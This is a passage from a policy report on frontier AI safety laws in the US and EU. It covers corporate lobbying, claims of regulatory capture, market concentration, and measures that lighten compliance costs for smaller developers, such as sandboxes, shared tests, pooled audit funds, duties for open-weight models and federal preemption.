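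| AVERI, Encode and Secure AI Now (safety groups) | Praised the FRONTIER Act, with reservations | July 2026 | Lori Trahan's office |
| OpenAI | Backed the FRONTIER Act's audits | September 2026 | CBS News |
| Anthropic | Pitched its own federal bill | By October 2026 | Reuters |

Companies also change their positions or support different versions of the same bill. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 three weeks before it became law. Lehane now lists SB 53 among the laws OpenAI has supported, although OpenAI lobbied against it at the time. Axios reported that in July 2026 OpenAI endorsed a Massachusetts safety bill that did not go as far as the version Anthropic had backed a few weeks earlier.

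Venture investors are among the strongest opponents of the state laws. Two of the best-known, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, back Kudon's network, and Y Combinator also signed the open-weights letter. Cohere's chief executive accepts that AI needs rules but objects to the largest companies writing them.

In its *Expert Brief*, the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, blames concentration on high entry barriers and anticompetitive practices. It doesn't conclude that governments should regulate AI less, and in *Open Markets Lambasts House Committee’s Blank Check to Silicon Valley Oligarchs* it opposed a 2025 House proposal to override state AI laws.

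### Motives and evidence of capture

In September, Vice President JD Vance said he was uneasy that the frontier companies were the ones asking for rules, according to amuse. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the big American laboratories are warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese models reduce their commercial advantage. The timing is a reason to examine their proposals closely. But Anthropic published its first safety policy in 2023, before Chinese open-weight models were serious competition, so fear of losing business can't be the whole explanation.

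A company may support a rule because it already complies, because it wants one national law instead of several state ones, because a rival's accident could damage the whole industry, or because it wants to keep rivals out. Its public statements can be the same in all four cases. The economist Bruce Yandle made a similar point in 1983 with his example of bootleggers and Baptists. Both groups favoured bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because they could sell more illegal drink, but the bootleggers' support did not show that the Baptists were wrong about alcohol.

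Large companies' support for a rule, or their opposition to it, does not prove whether the rule protects them from competition. CCIA, which represents some of the largest technology companies, opposed the Illinois audits, but that does not prove that audits help start-ups. It is more useful to ask what a rule would do. The Institute for Security and Technology did this with OpenAI's June blueprint, asking what would make it work rather than why the company wrote it.

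In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter sets a demanding test for proving capture. A critic must say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry deliberately caused the change.

Two proposals from 2026 nearly meet part of this test. In April, OpenAI backed Illinois SB 3444, a bill on liability for catastrophes. Experts told Fortune (2026) that it set a "very low" bar and was unlikely to pass. In October, Politico published the draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to legislators. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the draft would let outside evaluators certify themselves and would never let the Commerce Department set standards for them. The department would need a court order to block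 a model, and the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer.

Anthropic promised to revise its draft AI safety bill after safety groups objected (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Its head of federal affairs said the company wanted to make clearer that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators (quoted in Zvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

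Both proposals suggest that leading companies want weak rules for themselves. Neither would obviously have hurt smaller rivals, and self-certified evaluators would probably have made audits cheaper for everyone. The Illinois amendments fit the same pattern. Anthropic, a state agency, Senate Republicans and the safety group Secure AI all made requests that shaped them. The amendments delayed the audits by a year and ruled out new civil liability, according to Schweikert, but they also added new fees and more requirements for the framework. New York's legislators dropped their audit clause after heavy industry influence, the NYU centre reports.

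A rule that excluded rivals without improving safety would be evidence of entrenchment. For example, a leading company might persuade Congress to require three years of incident records before any frontier release, even though independent experts said the records added nothing to a good test of the model. A new company could not have those records. The closest real examples so far are procedural. The White House gave selected companies an early look at its review framework, and three leading companies are planning a standards authority but have not settled its membership rules.

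Statistics are unlikely to show soon whether safety rules protect the largest companies. Economists could check whether developers stay just below a rule's threshold, or whether fewer new companies enter the market where rules are stricter. But with only a dozen or two frontier developers in the world, one company's decision could change the result. Legislators will learn more from drafting records that show who asked for a clause, what reason they gave and whether independent experts agreed.

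### Concentration and entry

At the end of 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and all three companies were already at the frontier at the start of 2025. Safety rules can hardly explain their lead, since the first took effect only in August 2025.

The need for capital limits competition much more than compliance costs do. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by February 2025 it had released a frontier model, Grok-3. A new company could therefore reach the frontier in about two years, but xAI raised roughly $12 billion in 2024 alone. Among newer companies, Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion in July 2025, and Reflection AI raised the same amount that October. Two billion dollars would cover the hypothetical compliance budget for 200 years, but only a couple of the largest training runs at the prices expected in 2027.

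The market could become more concentrated after audits begin for reasons other than the audits. The 1996 Telecommunications Act was meant to promote competition, but Brookings observes that financial and technological forces favoured large companies that could bundle services and use profits from one business to support another. The leading AI developers have similar advantages. Google, for instance, can fund its models with advertising profits and offer them to people who already use its search engine.

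Open-weight models provide much of the competition from outside the leading group. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. They are still some months behind. Benchmark scores may make the gap look smaller than it is, because developers can train for well-known tests. Lehane says most open models compete on cost, control and speed, which can be enough for a customer who doesn't need the best model.

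Much of this competition comes from China. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, counted at least five Chinese laboratories whose open models matched or beat the best American one. A ban on Chinese models would therefore probably protect the US market leaders more than an annual audit would.

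## Ways to keep compliance within reach of smaller developers

Governments can help smaller developers by exempting them from some duties or by making those duties cheaper to meet. An exemption saves a developer more, but it also removes a check on the model. If developers instead share the cost of a test or an audit, the check can stay in place.

### Lighter duties and more time

All the US frontier laws give smaller developers fewer duties. In the earlier cost example, compliance costs about $1 million a year for a developer just below the FRONTIER Act's audit threshold and about $10 million for one just above it. But officials see neither a framework nor an audit from the smaller company, so they know much less about how it decides whether a model is safe to release.

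The bill would not cover start-ups that build products on other companies' models without changing them. But a start-up that trained its own frontier model would have to provide transparency and incident reports however little it earned, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its model. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, was therefore only partly right when he said that it covers only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" and not start-ups, as quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

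A company that becomes a large developer would have 90 days to comply under the FRONTIER Act, and Illinois allows the same time before an audit. Three months is short for hiring an auditor, but a company can usually predict when it will cross the federal threshold. For example, a two-year-old developer that has spent $800 million on AI and now spends $40 million a month would reach $1 billion in five months, giving it eight months in all to prepare.

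Congress could give such a company 90 days to publish its framework and a year to hire an auditor. That would spread out the first year's costs, but the framework could go up to nine months longer without an outside check. Congress could also require a full audit only every second year. If an audit costs $1 million, the developer would save $500,000 a year, but a model released just after one audit could go unaudited for almost two years. A short extra review whenever the developer releases a much more capable model would reduce that risk.

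### The EU's relief for small companies

The EU has the most detailed relief for small companies, but most of it covers high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, rather than general-purpose models. The AI Act originally reserved this relief for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which have fewer than 250 employees. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* extended much of it to "small mid-caps". These have fewer than 750 employees and up to €150 million in turnover, according to *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters* (2026), a guide from ACT, a trade group for small developers.

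SMEs and small mid-caps can now describe a high-risk system on a simplified form, which certifiers must accept, and can scale their quality-management system to their size. SMEs can simplify parts of that system further, but only if they have no partner or linked enterprises. A start-up that is one-quarter owned by a technology giant would therefore usually not qualify. The Act also requires lower certification fees for SMEs, but the July amendments did not extend that discount to small mid-caps.

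These measures mostly reduce paperwork. The regulation still requires the same level of protection from every company, so safety should decrease only slightly if the simplified form includes the important test results.

The lower fines weaken deterrence more. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, the maximum fine used to be 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever was higher, for every company except SMEs. Small mid-caps now face whichever is lower. A company with €100 million in turnover therefore faces a maximum of €3 million, down from €15 million. A mistake is less likely to bankrupt it, but the maximum penalty for a deliberate breach is also smaller.

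A different article sets the fines for general-purpose models, and it does not reduce the maximum for small companies. If the same company sold a general-purpose model, it could still be fined €15 million. The Act's preamble says smaller model providers should have simplified ways to comply, but ACT complains that the July amendments did not change their duties.

The amendments also postponed the high-risk rules, by 16 months for standalone systems. As ACT points out, a later deadline doesn't make compliance cheaper. The public goes without the rules' protection in the meantime, so the delay is only worthwhile if it results in standards that companies can use.

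### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial of a new AI system before it goes on sale. A start-up with a tool for sorting hospital patients by urgency might agree with the regulator to try it on 200 patients, with a doctor checking every decision. The regulator would explain what the law requires as problems came up, which could save the company a lot in legal fees.

Every EU country must have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The AI Office may also set up its own and would have to give priority to SMEs and small mid-caps. SMEs can normally use the national sandboxes for free. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith can't be fined under the AI Act for what happens in the trial, but it remains liable for any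 damage. Regulators therefore give up some deterrence, and patients could still be harmed if supervision is poor. ACT wants to see the entry requirements before it judges whether small teams will benefit.

Sandboxes are less useful for frontier models. The AI Office's sandbox would cover systems such as chatbots, but it would not suspend the duties that apply to the models they are built on. A trial with two hundred cooperative users would also reveal little about what criminals could do with the model. The Hugging Face breach showed that a model can cause harm before it has any customers.

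### Templates and shared tests

With a good template, a company without a legal department can see what a report must contain. The EU's Code of Practice already includes a Model Documentation Form, and the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary prescribe formats for developers' reports. In the earlier budget, staff and legal work cost $4 million a year, so a template that cut this work by a tenth would save $400,000 a year. The main danger is that companies will fill in the boxes with stock phrases and leave out any risk that isn't on the form. The form could require each company to explain what would make its conclusion wrong, which is hard to do with a stock phrase.

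Shared tests could save more because most of a test's cost comes from designing it. Britain's AISI took months to build its Zero Energy network. If it let a small developer use the network, 12 attempts would cost about $2,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per attempt.

AISI already gives away Inspect, its software for building and running evaluations. Publishing the tests is riskier, since developers can train their models on the answers. Readers could also learn something dangerous from a good test of biological-weapons knowledge. An institute could publish the software and some practice tasks, run the real tasks on its own computers, and replace them regularly.

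### Free testing and pooled audit funds

A public institute could also run the tests for smaller developers. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year through 2029 for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. If 20 smaller frontier developers each released two models a year and thorough testing cost $250,000 per model, the total would be $10 million a year, a tenth of that amount. Congress would still have to provide the money, because an authorisation only permits spending.

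Free public testing makes models less safe only if developers stop doing their own. A visiting team with a week to examine a model can miss problems that the developer's staff would find over several months, so the law should treat public tests as an addition to the developer's own testing.

Audits need a different arrangement, because someone has to read the company's records every year. A levy on all large developers could pay for them. Suppose ten developers each need a $1 million audit and together spend $100 billion a year on AI. A levy of 0.01 per cent of AI spending would cover the audits. The mid-sized developer from the earlier examples, which spends $667 million a year, would pay about $67,000 instead of $1 million. The market leader, which spends $20 billion, would pay $2 million.

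None of the frontier laws has such a fund. A fund would not necessarily weaken audits, and it could strengthen them if the regulator also chose the auditors. But a company that pays little for its audit has less reason to keep its records in order. The fund could address this by charging a developer for any extra hours auditors spend because its records are missing.

Legislators would need to know whether smaller developers were struggling to find or afford auditors, but the FRONTIER Act's annual report on the verifier market would not show this. Section 7 of the U.S. House of Representatives text would require the Government Accountability Office to cover the number, capacity and independence of licensed verifiers and any barriers to entry, and to recommend ways to protect their independence. The office would not have to report verifiers' prices or waiting times. It could also leave out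 compliance auditors, who don't need a licence but are the only auditors a mid-sized developer would have to hire. Congress could fix this by adding compliance auditors, fees and waiting times to the required topics.

### Relying on the original developer's audit

A company that adapts another firm's model should not have to repeat all the original tests. Suppose the ten-person company that fine-tunes a model to answer tax questions does so on the original developer's servers. The developer has already tested whether the model can help with weapons or hacking, and its filters still screen every request. The tax company could rely on that work, describe what it changed, and check that the model still refuses dangerous requests. It would avoid most of the assumed $150,000 cost of full compliance.

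As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification took more than a third of the original's training compute. Even then, the company's duties cover only the modification. This threshold exempts nearly all small companies from a provider's duties, but removing a model's safeguards can take very little compute. A better rule would let a company rely on the original developer's audit only while the tested safeguards stay on and the company adds no powerful new tools.

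The company also needs information from the original provider. The July amendments to the AI Act cover companies that turn someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, for example by making a general chatbot into a recruitment tool. The original provider must give these companies enough documentation to assess compliance, tell them about known failures and let them test the system. A provider that refuses can be fined.

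But the original provider is exempt from these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A large supplier could put that restriction in its standard terms, and a ten-person customer would have little power to negotiate.

The FRONTIER Act has no comparable right to information, but it would help indirectly. When a developer first let customers fine-tune a frontier model, it might have to assess the risk and publish a new transparency report, which a small customer could use as a starting point.

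### Open-weight developers

A developer of an open-weight model can write a framework, test the model and hire an auditor before release, as any developer can, but it cannot control the copies people download afterwards.

| Duty | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Framework, risk assessment, transparency report | Yes | Can update them, but not the copies |
| Outside tests and audits | Yes | Can test new attacks, but can't make users install a fix |
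| Protecting the weights from theft | Yes | No longer relevant |
| Filtering requests and banning users | Yes | Only on its own servers |
| Reporting incidents | Yes | Only those it hears about |
| Withdrawing the model | Yes | Can stop offering it, but can't delete copies |

Tests before release therefore have to be harder. A tester should assume someone will strip out the safeguards and should measure what the model can do without them. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and judged that it still fell short of the company's "High" threshold. A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Users can't switch this off like a filter, though a determined one could train the model on the missing material.

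If the stripped-down model is still too dangerous, the developer could offer it only through its own servers. But the developer would then lose the advantages of open release, and researchers couldn't examine the model freely. A staged release is a less drastic compromise, in which the developer offers the model on its servers for three months, watches how people misuse it and then decides whether to publish the weights. Under the FRONTIER Act, releasing the weights could count as a substantial modification, which would require a new risk assessment.

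The bill is unclear on whether a developer may argue that a similar model is already available for download. It counts a model's help with a weapon only if that help is "not publicly available", but it excludes public information only if that information is available from a source other than a foundation model. How this is resolved could determine whether a small developer may release a model that adds little to what criminals already have.

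After release, the law should require only what a developer can still do, such as warning users, publishing fixes, taking down its download page and maintaining an address for reports of misuse. The July regulation takes this approach in its new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. According to the preamble, a provider that runs its system through a website might have to follow up on reports of misuse, while corrections to an open-source release need only be reasonable for that kind of release.

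The FRONTIER Act would also let members of the public report incidents to the Under Secretary. This would be especially useful for open-weight models, because a hospital or a security company may see an attack that the developer never hears about.

The EU exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk. The limit is sensible because the documents cost about the same to write whether or not the weights are public, and officials can't have downloaded copies replaced with a safer version.

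### Accepting another government's audit

A smaller developer that sells in several places may have to prove the same thing several times. Under mutual recognition, one government accepts tests or audits carried out for another. The EU and the United States already do this for some products, such as telecommunications equipment, under a 1998 agreement that lets an approved European laboratory test a device against American rules, and vice versa.

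Suppose three governments each require a $1 million audit, and 70 per cent of the work is the same. Three separate audits would cost $3 million. If the second and third governments accepted the common part of the first audit, the developer would pay $1 million for the first and $300,000 for each of the others, or $1.6 million in all. The $1.4 million saving would matter more to a company with $200 million in revenue than to Google.

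If governments accept foreign audits, developers might go to the country with the most lenient auditors. Governments could guard against this by accepting only audits at an agreed level of assurance and by repeating a sample of them. The FRONTIER Act has no provision on accepting foreign audits. California's SB 53 has a limited form of recognition, under which the state can let developers follow an equivalent or stricter federal rule on incident reports instead of its own.

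### One national rulebook

Congress could go further and replace the state laws. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the bill would affect laws already in force, but the July summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. States could still enforce general laws, regulate companies that use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases.

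The override would have some odd results for the invented companies. The industrial giant would no longer need its Illinois audit, and it spends too little on AI to need a federal one. The research laboratory would still not need an audit, and no state could require one. No state requires the mid-sized developer to hire an auditor, but the federal law would, which would raise its costs.

The industry's case is stronger for AI laws in general than for the three frontier laws. Keith reports that Matt Schruers of the trade association CCIA argued at the 1 December panel that states may define AI products differently, and that smaller companies may leave states where compliance is too difficult. CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of that is extra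 tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate relies on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, and states enacted 131 of these in 2025. The three frontier laws are much alike and spare most small companies, so replacing them would save far less.

Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, defended the states on the same panel, saying that they acted because Congress had not and that they can try different approaches for Congress to build on. He objected to a three-year ban on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI". The three-year limit comes from the wider June draft, as Saxena describes it. The override in the FRONTIER Act has no end date, so his objection applies more strongly to it.

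Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, which is close to what the FRONTIER Act does. But he also plans to reintroduce a Utah bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents. The Act's override of state law would probably block those requirements if they covered catastrophic risk.

Privacy groups want Congress to adopt the strongest state protections. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) said that courts could then settle any direct conflicts as usual. EPIC has also opposed attempts to override state laws without Congress, including a December 2025 presidential order that set up a task force to challenge state laws in court (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of large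 technology companies, said the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

Trahan's November proposal would make the federal law a minimum, overriding only state rules that are less protective. A federal deadline of 72 hours for incident reports would presumably replace California's 15-day deadline. If California shortened its deadline to 48 hours, as its agencies have recommended, the state rule would remain in force. A small developer could then comply everywhere by filing every report within 48 hours.

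Audit rules are harder to rank. The Illinois audit covers misleading statements, which the federal compliance audit does not, but the federal auditor could question staff. If both rules survived, one auditor could probably satisfy them in a single visit, but the developer would first need to know that both applied. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide which law is more protective. If the courts decide, large companies can afford to litigate, but small ones may have to follow both laws. An official list of the surviving state rules, and a common form to which states could add their own questions, would keep most of the benefit of a single rulebook without stopping states from requiring more.

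### A small company with a dangerous model

Relief for small companies is hardest to justify when the model is dangerous. For example, a company with 30 employees and a budget of $8 million a year might fine-tune an open-weight model to find security flaws and end up with one that is very good at breaking into hospital networks.

A government could exempt a smaller developer, pay for a few essential checks, or hold it to the same standard as a large developer. Suppose the essential checks cost $600,000 a year and prevent 80 per cent of the expected damage, while the full standard costs $10 million a year and prevents 90 per cent. The table compares two models that each have a 1 in 200 chance per year of causing serious damage. One would cause $2 billion in damage, an average of $10 million a year, and the other would cause $40 billion.

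| Approach | Cost of checks | Remaining damage, $2 billion case | Total | Remaining damage, $40 billion case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt the company | $0 | $10 million | $10 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Subsidise essential checks | $0.6 million | $2 million | $2.6 million | $40 million | $40.6 million |
| Full standard | $10 million | $1 million | $11 million | $20 million | $30 million |

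In the $2 billion case, the subsidised checks are clearly best, and the full standard costs society more than doing nothing. The full standard becomes better than the subsidised checks once the expected damage without any checks exceeds $94 million a year, because the extra tenth of that damage it prevents is then worth more than the extra $9.4 million it costs.

The company can't pay $10 million from a budget of $8 million, so without help the full standard would force it to drop the model or sell it to a larger firm. In the $40 billion case, that may be the right result. Even with every safeguard, the expected damage is $20 million a year, and few products from a company of this size would be worth that much to the public.

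A dangerous model can do the same harm to hospitals whether its developer is large or small, so smaller developers should get less paperwork and help with costs, but not weaker safeguards. A public laboratory could give each new model a short, free screening test. A harmless model would then need only a brief report. A dangerous one would need safeguards as strong as a large developer's, and the company could not release it until those safeguards worked. Public money would help pay for the tests and the audit.

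Screening would have to be compulsory for models above some level of capability or compute, because a company that expects to fail has a reason not to come forward. A false alarm could ruin a company with one product, which is a good reason to guarantee a second test within days. The government could lend companies the money for safeguards rather than pay for them outright, which would reward companies for building dangerous models.

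The FRONTIER Act as introduced would mostly exempt a small frontier developer and rely on an emergency order if something went wrong. The Secretary could block access to a hacking model for everyone except verified security researchers, which might keep a small company in business.

But these orders apply only to frontier developers. If fine-tuning an open-weight model doesn't make the 30-person company a frontier developer, the Secretary could issue an order against it only if the original model was already under one. The European Commission could act sooner if it designated the model as a systemic risk. Congress could give the Secretary a similar power over any model that failed a public laboratory's test, regardless of the size of the company or its training run.
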